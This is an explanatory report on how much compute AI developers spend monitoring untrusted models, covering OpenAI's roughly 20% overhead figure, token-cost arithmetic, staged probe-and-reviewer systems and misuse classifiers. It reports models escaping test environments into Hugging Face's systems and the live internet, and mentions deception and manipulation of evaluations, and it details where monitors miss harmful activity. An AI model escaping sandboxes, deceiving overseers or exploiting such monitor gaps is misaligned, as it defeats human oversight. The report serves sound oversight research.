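# How much inference compute AI developers should spend on monitoring models they do not fully trust

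## What monitoring is and which compute is being counted

Companies that build advanced AI now use some of their models to monitor others. This takes computing power that could otherwise go to research or to customers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) puts the compute used for monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored", with large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI had just expanded its monitoring after models in a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code.

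Some press coverage overstated what the 20% figure covers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) first described it correctly, as extra compute relative to the monitored work, but in the next sentence referred to "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" policing other models. The Spanish technology site Xataka warned against this interpretation, saying that OpenAI was not claiming to devote 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to making models behave. But Xataka then described the new monitoring as a 20% increase in the compute OpenAI already spent on inference, when the figure applies only to monitored inference.

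How far apart these readings are depends on what inference is, and on how much of it a developer monitors.

### Inference, agents and transcripts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output. Inference is running the model to produce output one token at a time, without changing the weights.

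Inference compute is the computing power used to run a model for any purpose, including during training, and not only to serve customers. This affects the arithmetic because much of the training of recent models is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and an update to the weights makes the better-rated behaviour more likely. Producing those attempts is inference, even though no customer sees them. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, an article on OpenAI's system for halting research jobs, counts this kind of sampling as research inference, along with evaluations and data processing.

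Much of this inference now comes from agents. An agent is a model with a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. It takes a step, gets the result, and takes another step, sometimes for many hours. A session's transcript records the instructions, the model's reasoning, and each use of a tool with its result. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is the text the model writes before it answers or acts.

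Agents are also the reason developers monitor models. When a chatbot gives a bad answer, a person decides what to do with it, but an agent with access to a company's code may act before anyone reviews its decision. Developers worry most about untrusted models, which are capable enough that the developer cannot rule out that they would deliberately act against its intentions. A model can be untrusted even if no one has caught it doing anything wrong.

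### What a monitor does

A monitor is a model or classifier that examines another model's activity and flags whatever looks harmful or unauthorised. Monitors vary widely in how much compute they use. Activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state while it runs, add very little because the model has to compute that state anyway. A second language model that reads the transcript adds much more, because it uses compute on every token it reads. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system that uses both kinds of monitor: probes screen most activity first, a reviewer model examines recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent follows up on whatever the reviewer flags. The investigating agents can go back through an agent's whole transcript, according to an OpenAI statement reproduced in RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ може зламати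 систему зсередини*.

A log of an agent's actions is shorter than a record that includes its reasoning, but OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring the chain of thought worked substantially better than monitoring actions and final outputs alone in almost every setting it studied. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves the intention out.

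That advantage may shrink. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Their evidence is indirect and rests on two proxies that they call imperfect. The first is how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and the second is how much it can control what its written reasoning contains. If they are right, the 20% figure is not fixed, and a developer may have to spend more to detect the same things.

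Monitors also differ in timing. Blocking monitoring holds an action until the review is finished. Asynchronous monitoring runs alongside the activity or after it, without delaying it. The system OpenAI described in August is asynchronous, and the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces something worrying. In a case from September, a model in training reached the live internet from an environment that should have had no connection. In OpenAI's account, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. That is quick for a human investigation, but an agent can do a lot in 15 minutes, and even a prompt alert comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Blocking avoids this by making the agent wait, but a count of compute will mostly leave out that delay. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's plans for its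 internal coding agents included a move towards blocking monitoring for high-risk actions.

The rest of this report is mainly about internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models for its own work. OpenAI places it between research, where models run in closed-off environments, and external deployment, where the public or other organisations get access. Internal use often comes before release, so employees work with a model when the company has the least experience of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The company paused access and, before restoring some of it, added monitoring of whole runs in place of single steps.

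### Four ratios

Even if a developer knows exactly how much compute its monitors use, it can express that amount as a percentage of at least four different quantities, and it could honestly call any of those percentages the "monitoring overhead".

Dividing monitoring compute by the inference compute that the monitors examine gives the monitoring overhead, which is the ratio OpenAI published. Dividing by all the developer's inference compute gives a smaller number, unless all of that inference is monitored. Dividing by all compute gives a still smaller number, because that total also includes updating weights and other work that is not inference. The last option is to divide the cost of monitoring by total spending, which includes salaries, marketing and offices.

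Three quantities connect the first ratio to the third. Let *a* be the share of the developer's compute that is inference, *k* the share of that inference that is monitored, and *o* the overhead. All compute comes to 100 units before any monitor runs. Inference is then 100 × *a* units, the monitored part of it is 100 × *a* × *k*, and the monitors need *o* times that. So monitoring adds

*a* × *k* × *o*

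to the compute bill. Take an invented developer with *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.4 and *o* = 0.2. Of its 100 units, 50 are inference, and 20 of those 50 have a monitor on them. The monitors use a fifth of 20, which is 4 units. Monitoring adds 4%.

Converting compute to money also requires knowing the share of total spending that goes to compute. The four ratios below assume this share is 70% for the invented developer.

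| Monitoring compute divided by | Formula | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored inference | *o* | 20% |
| All inference | *k* × *o* | 8% |
| All compute | *a* × *k* × *o* | 4% |
| Total spending | *a* × *k* × *o* × compute's share of spending | 2.8% |

The same monitoring therefore uses 20% or 2.8% of compute, depending on which compute is counted. A critic who wants monitoring to look excessive will quote the top row, and a company that wants to look generous may be happy for people to misread that figure as a share of the compute counted in the third row.

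For the popular reading to be right, and monitoring to add 20% to all compute, *a* and *k* would both have to be 1: no compute spent on anything except inference, and a monitor on all of it. Even then "a fifth of a cluster" would be slightly off. If 100 units of work need 20 units of monitoring, the cluster has to supply 120, and the monitors use a sixth of it. (For the invented developer this correction hardly matters. Four units out of 104 is 3.8%.)

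The formula treats *o* as one number, but it is an average across workloads. Suppose 30% of the invented developer's inference is simple jobs with a 10% overhead, and another 10% is long agent sessions with a 50% overhead. Coverage is still 40% and the average overhead is still 20%. Monitoring another tenth of its inference would add 0.5% to the compute bill if the new work resembles the simple jobs, and 2.5% if it resembles the agent sessions. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially across workloads, so multiplying the 20% by a larger *k* won't give a reliable estimate.

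The numerator leaves out some of the resources used for oversight. One is the time of the people who answer alerts, which belongs in the money ratio but uses no compute. Another is the extra inference compute that OpenAI calls the "monitorability tax". In its work on monitorability, OpenAI found that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it reasons for longer, which takes more compute but makes it easier to monitor. A developer that chose this option would be using compute for oversight, but the accounts would show it as ordinary inference.

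### What outsiders can fill in

For OpenAI itself, only a rough value of *o* is public. One might derive *a* from existing estimates, but they disagree. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, used figures from investor documents that journalists had seen to estimate that OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, or about 30% of its roughly $6 billion in compute spending. Epoch warns against treating the figures as completely reliable, partly because they include projections for the last months of the year. The Decoder reported a much higher amount for inference that year, $3.77 billion, based on leaked figures published by the writer Ed Zitron.

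Another problem with the 30% is that it presumably excludes the sampling inside reinforcement learning runs, because Epoch separates inference from research and development. The formula needs a definition that counts this sampling as inference, so *a* should be higher. Both figures also describe 2024, when agents did far less work than they do now.

Converting a share of compute into a share of total spending raises the same problem of categories. A later Epoch AI study of whether AI companies can become profitable estimated that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference compute from August to December 2025, and counted salaries and marketing separately. A given percentage of inference compute is therefore a smaller percentage of total spending.

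OpenAI did not disclose *k*, the share of its total compute that it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By the end of October, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The 20% estimate predates that expansion, so the share has almost certainly grown since.

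### What has to be decided

A developer chooses the overhead *o* and the coverage *k*, within limits. A low overhead may mean that engineers have found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with less compute, or that the monitors read less. High coverage is also ambiguous. A probe on every token gives *k* = 1 with almost no extra compute, but it may miss subtle misbehaviour. Judging either number therefore requires knowing how much misbehaviour the monitoring detects.

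If the invented developer cannot get more chips, the 4 units for monitoring must come out of its existing 100. If all activities give up compute in proportion, each loses just under 4%. If research alone gives it up, and research has 40 of the 100 units, then research loses a tenth of its compute. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for it, so something like the second arrangement may apply there.

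For now, the decision rests mostly with the company that would otherwise use the compute. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company is now rewriting, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee provides oversight. The people who decide how large *o* and *k* should be must therefore also decide which research or customers will go without that compute.

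## What it costs for one model to read another model's work

A monitoring overhead such as OpenAI's 20% can be derived with a fairly short calculation. A monitor that is itself a language model reads and writes tokens, and reading a token costs a different amount from writing one. The overhead also depends on how often the monitor rereads the same transcript, and on whether the computer still holds the results of the earlier reading or must recompute them.

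### Reading, writing and rereading

AI companies charge more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads, five times as much on most current price lists. Both take about the same arithmetic per token, but writing uses the chips less efficiently. When a model reads a transcript, all the text is available from the start, so the chips can fetch the model's weights from memory once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. When it writes, each token depends on the one before, so the chips have to fetch the weights again for every token, and they spend much of that time waiting for memory. Serving many users at once reduces this inefficiency, because one pass through the weights can produce the next token for each user, but writing is still slower.

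This favours monitoring, because a monitor mostly reads. Its output can be a short verdict, or a few pages if it reasons first.

Most of the money goes to rereading. A language model doesn't retain a session between calls, so at every step the agent's software resends the whole session so far, with the latest tool result added at the end. Without prompt caching, a model taking 200 steps would process its opening instructions 200 times. With it, the provider stores the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and reuses them when a new request begins with exactly the same text. *Silent and Costly* (2026), a study of how agent software gets caching wrong, reports that cached input costs roughly a tenth of the normal price and that caching cuts response time by up to 80%.

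A monitor normally can't use the agent's cache, because the match has to be exact from the first token and the monitor's request opens with its own instructions. If the monitor is a different model, it couldn't use the stored results anyway, since they were computed with other weights. It therefore needs its own cache, which works only if engineers lay out its requests so that new text always goes at the end. Putting the current time at the top of the prompt, for example, would break the match whenever the time changed.

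### A worked session

List prices give a rough idea of the cost. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read, $20 per million written, and $0.20 per million read from a cache. Google Cloud lists the same three rates for Gemini 4 Argon from December 2026.

Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, writes 100,000 tokens and receives 300,000 from its tools. The transcript grows to 400,000 tokens, and averages 200,000 over the session. Writing costs $2.00, and reading the tool results for the first time costs $1.20. Rereading amounts to 200 steps times 200,000 tokens, which is 40 million tokens, and even at the cached rate that is $8.00. The whole session costs $11.20. (Entering new text in the cache costs extra, which would add about $0.80. The example ignores it, for the agent and for the monitor.)

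Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, estimates that cached reading makes up 96 to 99% of coding agents' token spending. In this session, cached reading accounts for 99% of the tokens but only 71% of the bill.

If the same model acts as a monitor, reading the finished transcript once and writing 5,000 tokens about it, the review costs $1.70, or 15% of the session's cost. The table compares this with other arrangements. Its last column uses OpenAI's listed rates for GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, which were the same except that cached reading cost $0.40, a tenth of the input price. At those rates the session costs $19.20, of which $16 is for rereading.

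| Review | Cost | Overhead | Overhead with cached reading at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once at the end, same model | $1.70 | 15% | 9% |
| Once at the end, model at half the price | $0.85 | 8% | 4% |
| Whole transcript every ten steps, cached | $2.40 | 21% | 17% |
| Whole transcript every ten steps, no cache | $16.00 | 143% | 83% |
| Whole transcript every step, cached | $9.60 | 86% | 92% |
| Whole transcript every step, no cache | $160.00 | 1,430% | 833% |

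The four lower rows include only the cost of reading. If the monitor also wrote 5,000 tokens after every step, that would add $20, which is more than the agent's entire session cost.

Halving the monitor's price halves the cost in any row. Moving from one review to 200 multiplies the cost by more than five with a cache, and by more than ninety without one. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 per million tokens read, a fortieth of the price used here. If Luna reread the whole transcript at every step without a cache, it would still cost $4.00, more than twice as much as one review at the end by the model that is forty times as expensive. A developer who wants a smaller bill should therefore consider the review schedule and the cache before looking for a smaller monitor.

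A developer could also have the monitor read only the new text at each step. The monitor then reads 400,000 tokens in total, as many as in a single review at the end, plus its own instructions each time. But it judges each step without the history, and OpenAI's experience with long tasks led the company to monitor whole runs.

A review costs 18 cents if it can reuse the agent's cache. This requires using the same model for the review and sending a request that repeats the agent's session exactly, with the review question at the end. But the developer would then be relying on an untrusted model to review its own session.

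Monitoring overhead also falls as sessions get longer. The agent rereads the transcript at every step, so its rereading grows with the square of the number of steps, while a single review at the end grows only in proportion. If the agent works the same way at each step, a 50-step session costs $1.30 and its review costs $0.50, an overhead of 38%. A 400-step session costs $38.40 and its review costs $3.30, an overhead of 9%. Session length alone could explain some of the differences in overhead that OpenAI sees between workloads.

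### How far a developer can rely on the cache

The cached rows in the table assume that caching always works. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found that caching cut costs by 41 to 80% on long agent tasks with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the worked session, which would cost about $162 without a cache, caching saves 93%. Part of the gap presumably comes from the steeper discounts that companies have introduced since the study. A monitor that rereads at every step would cost $160 without caching. If caching saved only 80% of that, the monitor would still cost $32, nearly three times as much as the session it watches.

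Caches also expire. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, and writing text to a one-hour cache costs twice the normal input price. If a monitor runs every twenty minutes, the five-minute cache will have expired each time. Google charges $0.50 per million tokens per hour to store a cache for one of its Gemini models, rising to $1 from January 2027. At the lower rate, storing the full 400,000-token transcript costs 20 cents an hour. Less frequent review therefore reduces the number of rereadings but raises the cost of each one.

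### Why a probe costs almost nothing

An activation probe avoids nearly all of this because it uses the monitored model's internal state, which is a long list of numbers for each token. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight of its own and adds up the results. A hypothetical model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 100 billion multiplications per token to run. If its internal state has 10,000 numbers, a probe adds 10,000 multiplications, or one part in ten million. Even a hundred probes would add too little computation to notice.

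This holds only while the model is running. At two bytes per number, the internal state for the whole session takes up 8 gigabytes. The transcript takes up 1.6 megabytes, using Anthropic's rule of thumb of four characters per token. A developer that wants to try a new probe on last month's sessions must either have saved their internal states or run the model over the transcripts again, which takes as much compute as having it read them. Engineers also have to train a new probe for each new model, because the internal states of two models don't correspond.

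### Delay, storage and engineering

The delay from blocking review depends on how many steps it holds up. If a review takes five seconds, holding up all 200 steps adds about 17 minutes to the session. Holding up only the ten riskiest steps adds less than a minute.

Waiting for human approval can also add compute. If a person takes ten minutes to approve an action, a five-minute cache of the agent's session will have expired, and the agent will have to reread the session without it. For a session of 200,000 tokens, this raises the reading cost of the next step from 4 cents to about $1.00. Ten such approvals would nearly double the cost of the session.

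OpenAI currently charges up to five times as much for the same GPT-6.2 Sol tokens depending on how soon the customer needs them. According to its *Flagship models*, eligible background requests cost 40% less than the standard rate if the customer can wait up to eight hours. The fastest mode costs three times the standard rate, and will cost six times from March 2027. Anthropic gives a 50% discount for work that can wait in a batch, which would bring the review at the end down to 85 cents. Its fast mode doubles the rates for Opus 5.5, and a monitor that reread everything at every step in that mode would cost $19.20 even with caching.

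A developer can make asynchronous monitoring cheap by running it when chips would otherwise be idle. But the discount is only worthwhile if a late alert is still useful. An eight-hour queue is a poor fit for OpenAI's aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes of a worrying finding.

Storage adds little to the cost of monitoring if engineers are careful about what they log. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* that if a bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use of its agents, storing and processing the records would become impractically expensive. The storage cost depends on what the log contains. The transcript in our example is 1.6 megabytes, but a log that saves every request in full repeats the transcript at each step and takes up about 160 megabytes. OpenAI charges $0.10 per gigabyte per day for searchable file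 storage. At that rate, storing the compact log for a month costs half a cent, and storing the repetitive one costs 48 cents, or 4% of the session's cost. Processing the records is the larger expense, and the table above supports the paper's concern about it.

Srikumar and Nguyen also consider the strain on the people who review alerts. They cite a burnout figure of 71% in cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day. They add that most businesses haven't yet made the engineering investment that efficient monitoring needs. That investment is largely a fixed cost, so a developer running millions of agent sessions can spread it across all of them, and will recover it quickly if the engineers' work moves a monitor from the bottom row of the table to the row above.

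### Where prices mislead about compute

All these figures are prices, but the overhead is supposed to be a ratio of compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI kept about 30% of its revenue after paying for inference in the months when GPT-5 was its main model. That margin covers the whole company, including the cost of serving free users, so the margin on paid tokens may be quite different. If the margin were the same for every kind of token, it would cancel when one price is divided by another. The ratio is distorted because relative prices can differ from relative compute.

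Monitoring overhead rises as cached reading gets cheaper. In June 2026, Anthropic charged a tenth of the input price for cached reading on every Claude model. The rate for Opus 5.5 is now a twentieth. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for reading, $40 for writing and $0.20 for cached reading, a fortieth of the reading price. For the same session with the same review at the end, the overhead under these three price structures is 9%, 15% and 24% respectively. It rises because the agent's rereading gets cheaper, while a monitor that reads the transcript for the first time gets no discount. Some of the fall in the cached price probably reflects better engineering, but outsiders can't tell how much.

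It is also hard to tell from a price cut whether a model now needs less compute. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, about a month after announcing the model. Woolf thinks it reasonable to read the summer's price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic as responses to each other and to cheaper competitors. He also quotes Anthropic as saying that Opus 5.5 needs less compute to serve than Opus 5 did. According to Franzen, OpenAI likewise told customers that improvements to inference and caching had made GPT-6 Sol and Luna cheaper. Both explanations can be true at once. Temporary offers don't reflect a change in compute. Google's promotion, for example, halves the price of Gemini 4 Argon until the end of November, but the model will need just as much compute in December.

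A model relates each token to all the earlier ones, so reading the end of a long transcript takes more computing per token than reading the beginning. Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000. In September, OpenAI charged double for reading long prompts. An estimate based on a flat price will tend to understate how much computing a monitor uses when it reads whole sessions.

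However, the list price may be the better measure of cost for a developer that is short of chips and could have sold the capacity it uses for monitoring, because it gives up roughly that much revenue.

### Whether a weaker monitor is cheaper

Within one generation of a company's models, the weaker model nearly always costs less per token. Across generations, the weaker model often costs as much or more. GPT-6 Sol beat its predecessor on benchmarks and cost half as much. In October 2026 Anthropic still listed Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written. If Opus 4.1 could take in the example's transcript, one review at the end would cost about $6.40, against $1.70 for the much stronger Opus 5.5. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because Anthropic's newer models can split the same text into up to 35% more tokens. At that extreme, Opus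 4.1 would read fewer tokens and its review would cost $4.80, still 43% of the cost of the session. Developers may trust a weaker model more, which is a reason to consider old models as monitors, but those models can cost more to run.

Companies also claim that stronger models cost less per task, regardless of the price per token. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra to finish tasks with fewer tokens and fewer retries. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports OpenAI's claim that the newer, smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of GPT-6 Astra on a programming benchmark at about a fifth of the cost. These figures come from vendors, and none of them is about monitoring.

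There is reason to doubt that these savings carry over to monitoring. A model can save money on coding by writing less and retrying less because it decides how much work to do, but a monitor has to read whatever the agent produced. Reading accounts for $1.60 of the $1.70 cost of a review at the end, so a stronger monitor that reached its verdict in half the words would save 5 cents. The cost of a single read-through therefore depends almost entirely on the price per token read, so the model with the lower price is the less expensive monitor.

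When the monitor reasons at every step, a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower total cost. With caching, a half-price monitor that writes 5,000 tokens per step costs $14.80 over the session, while a full-price monitor that writes 1,000 costs $13.60. Very low prices can also come with limits on length. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million tokens read, but only for prompts under 100,000 tokens, a quarter of the length of the example's transcript. At that rate, the monitor would have to read the session in pieces and would lose some of the context that makes a full review worth paying for. A weak monitor can also add costs if it raises more false alarms and each one goes to a more expensive model or to a person.

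## Screening everything cheaply and reading closely only what is flagged

Staged monitoring lets a developer avoid relying only on a probe, which may miss subtle misbehaviour, without having a language model read every transcript. A monitor that uses little compute checks all activity, and one that uses more reads only what the first flags, often together with a random sample of the rest. Nearly all activity is harmless, so if the first monitor is reasonably good at recognising harmless activity, the second has little to read.

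### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the staged system the company uses on its own models. The system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI sets to flag as many potential problems as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. A false alarm here does little harm because it only leads to another automated check. OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article about the post, the company does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown kinds of misalignment. If the next layer finds misbehaviour in this sample, OpenAI learns that its probes are missing something.

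Layer 1, the reviewer model, checks the agent's recent activity for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. It has the same context the agent had when it acted. Reinforcement learning runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, which could mean that they flag too much of this work or too little. For both workloads, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

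When the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent in Layer 2 reconstructs what happened. It can write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. It can also check what an evaluation was for, since a security test may require actions that look like an attack. OpenAI's security investigators look for incidents that someone may have to stop, such as an agent escaping its test environment. Separate alignment investigators look for behaviour that deserves further research even if it poses no immediate danger.

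Layer 3 applies only to sensitive work, including evaluations, reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs, other system records and reports of earlier incidents. A network log records which connections a machine made, regardless of what the agent wrote about them. The security investigator uses this evidence to decide whether to alert a person. For work that doesn't go through Layer 3, the investigator in Layer 2 can raise the alert itself. Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically.

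### The formulas for cost and recall

Let *p* be the share of activity that the probes flag, and *s* the share of the remainder that the developer samples at random. The reviewer then reads this share of all activity:

*r* = *p* + *s* × (1 − *p*)

Let *f* be the share of this that the reviewer flags for the investigator. The costs of the probes, the reviewer and the investigator are *c*₀, *c*₁ and *c*₂, each as a share of the inference compute of the activity it examines. Leaving out the comparison with system logs, the monitoring overhead is

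*o* = *c*₀ + *r* × *c*₁ + *r* × *f* × *c*₂

Recall is the share of harmful activity that a monitor flags. Let *h*₀ be the recall of the probes and *h*₁ the recall of the reviewer on the harmful activity that reaches it. If the investigator never dismisses a real case, the recall of the whole system is

(*h*₀ + *s* × (1 − *h*₀)) × *h*₁

In an invented example, the probes use 0.1% as much compute as the inference they monitor, the reviewer uses 10% as much as the inference it reads, and the investigator uses 100%. The probes flag 5% of activity, the developer samples 5% of the rest, and the reviewer sends 1% of what it reads to the investigator. Out of a million sessions of equal length, the probes flag 50,000 and the sample adds 47,500, so the reviewer reads 97,500 and sends 975 to the investigator. As a share of the compute used by all million sessions, the probes use 0.1%, the reviewer just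 under 1%, and the investigator just under 0.1%, for a total of about 1.2%. If the reviewer read all million sessions, it would use 10% and send 10,000 sessions to the investigator, which would use another 1%, for a total of 11%.

Suppose the probes catch 80% of harmful activity and the reviewer catches 90%. Of every 100 harmful sessions, the probes flag 80 and the random sample adds one more, so 81 reach the reviewer. It catches 90% of those, which makes recall 73%, compared with 90% if it reads everything. The staged system saves about nine-tenths of the compute but misses 27 of every 100 harmful sessions instead of 10. Nineteen of the 27 never reach the reviewer, so improving the reviewer or the investigator would not catch them.

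The table shows what the developer could do with a little more compute. All the figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Activity the reviewer reads | Overhead | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged, as above | 9.75% | 1.2% | 73% |
| Staged, with a reviewer that costs twice as much and catches 99% | 9.75% | 2.1% | 80% |
| Staged, with probes that flag 20% of activity and catch 95% of what is harmful | 24% | 2.7% | 86% |
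| Reviewer reads everything | 100% | 11% | 90% |

Even with a near-perfect reviewer, recall is only 80%, because the probes and the sample send the reviewer only 81% of the harmful sessions. Setting the probes to flag more activity raises that limit. The gain in practice depends on the probes and on whether the harmful sessions they miss score just below the threshold or far below it.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of low-compute classifiers for screening text, describes the same trade-off, in which passing on more cases takes more compute but lets less harmful text through. In its tests, though, passing on more cases changed a combined score for misses and false alarms by only a few thousandths on four datasets. On a fifth dataset, of toxic text, the setting that passed on more cases sent most samples to the stage that uses the most compute and raised the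 delay from about 59 to 75 milliseconds.

The recall formula also assumes that the reviewer does equally well on the sessions the probes flag and those they miss. If the probes also miss all ten of the sessions in 100 that the reviewer misses, the staged system catches 80.5%, and adding the probes lowers recall by less than the formula suggests. If the probes flag all ten, the system catches 71%. A developer therefore learns more from testing the stages together than from measuring each one separately.

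Despite these losses, staging can be worthwhile. *Control Tax*, a 2026 ICLR paper by Terekhov, Liu and colleagues, found that developers can get most of the safety at a fraction of the cost.

Workloads that skip the probes don't get the saving. If half of the hypothetical developer's activity went straight to the reviewer, the average overhead would be about 6%, five times what it would be if the probes screened everything first. This may partly explain why OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% is so far above 1%, if the same workloads already skipped the probes in August. Frequent reviews would also raise the overhead.

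### How far overhead has fallen in classifiers against misuse

The best public figures on staged monitoring come from classifiers that detect misuse, such as a user asking for help with a biological weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes Anthropic's original system. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" setting out what its model may and may not help with, and used it to generate synthetic training examples. It then trained one classifier to screen users' prompts and another to screen the model's answers. *Exstill* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's evaluation on 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

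It also added 23.7% to inference overhead. Anthropic estimated such overheads by counting the tokens each classifier would read and write for 1,000 random prompts and answers from its chatbot's traffic. The prompt classifier writes a single token and the answer classifier writes none, so almost all the overhead comes from reading.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced the compute its classifiers used. Anthropic first replaced the earlier pair of classifiers with a single one, built from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, that judged each answer together with its prompt. This improved detection but used 50% more compute than the pair, because a larger model was reading the answers.

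Next they added a screening model about a third the size of the main classifier, which passed roughly 10% of traffic on to it. Compute fell by a factor of 5.4. Screening accounts for less than half of that improvement, because a newer main classifier with better engineering would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own. The screening model now used about 77% of the total. Because it runs on all traffic and needs about a third as much compute as the main classifier, the total cannot fall below about a third of what the main classifier would use on all traffic.

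A probe removes that limit because running it takes almost no compute. Anthropic's final system runs a probe on all traffic and sends whatever the probe flags to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. During a month's trial on real traffic, the probe flagged 5.5%. The previous system used a third of the compute of a full reading for screening and another tenth for the main classifier, or 43% in total. The new one uses about 5.5%, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports.

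| Anthropic's system | Compute relative to the earlier pair | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for prompt and answer together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small screening model, then classifier | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

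If the earlier pair used compute equal to 23.7% of inference, 3.5% of that is about 0.8%. This fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1%, which *Exstill* reports for traffic on Claude Opus 4. Srikumar and Nguyen cite this fall in overhead to argue that businesses should match the depth of monitoring to each agent's risk, much as network engineers log only a sample of data packets.

The evidence on compute use is stronger than the evidence on detection. The vulnerability rates in the table rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries, so the final system's apparent lead over the two before it could be luck. Staging also doesn't account for most of the drop in refusal rate that the paper highlights, from the 0.38% Sharma and colleagues reported for the original classifiers to 0.05% for the final system. The paper's own version of the original pair had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

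Still, in one of the tests, staging saved compute without reducing detection. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain dangerous information, a probe followed by a small classifier did better than the small classifier reading everything, at about a hundredth of the compute. The probe alone was nearly as good as the classifier, so little was lost at the first stage. When the probe passed an exchange on, the system combined the two scores, which helped because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The invented case above has neither advantage, because its probes are clearly weaker than its reviewer and the reviewer's verdict does not use their scores.

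Google DeepMind has also deployed probes against misuse on its Gemini models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to tell apart from legitimate security work. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. Anthropic's and OpenAI's probes pass on everything that scores above a threshold, but Google DeepMind's system sends only uncertain cases to a language model. It classifies prompts with very low scores as harmless and those with very high scores as harmful without using the language model.

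With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the combination had a lower error rate than Flash alone and used about a fiftieth of the inference compute. The error rate is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so it is a poor measure of recall. The error bars are also wide and overlap for most settings tested, so a cautious reading is that the combination did about as well as Flash alone with far less compute.

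Kramár and colleagues also found that a probe can fail badly on text that differs from its training data. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of the short attacks in the test but 99% of the very long ones. A better design, also trained only on short prompts, missed 3% of the very long attacks. Training on long prompts worked just as well but cost 22 times as much. This matters in practice because agent sessions can be long, and developers need to budget for training a probe even if running it costs almost nothing.

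### Why the savings may not carry over to misaligned models

Both companies' results concern users who ask for something harmful. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of the month's research papers, points out that neither system deals with a model that misbehaves on its own. Catching such a model should be harder, for several reasons.

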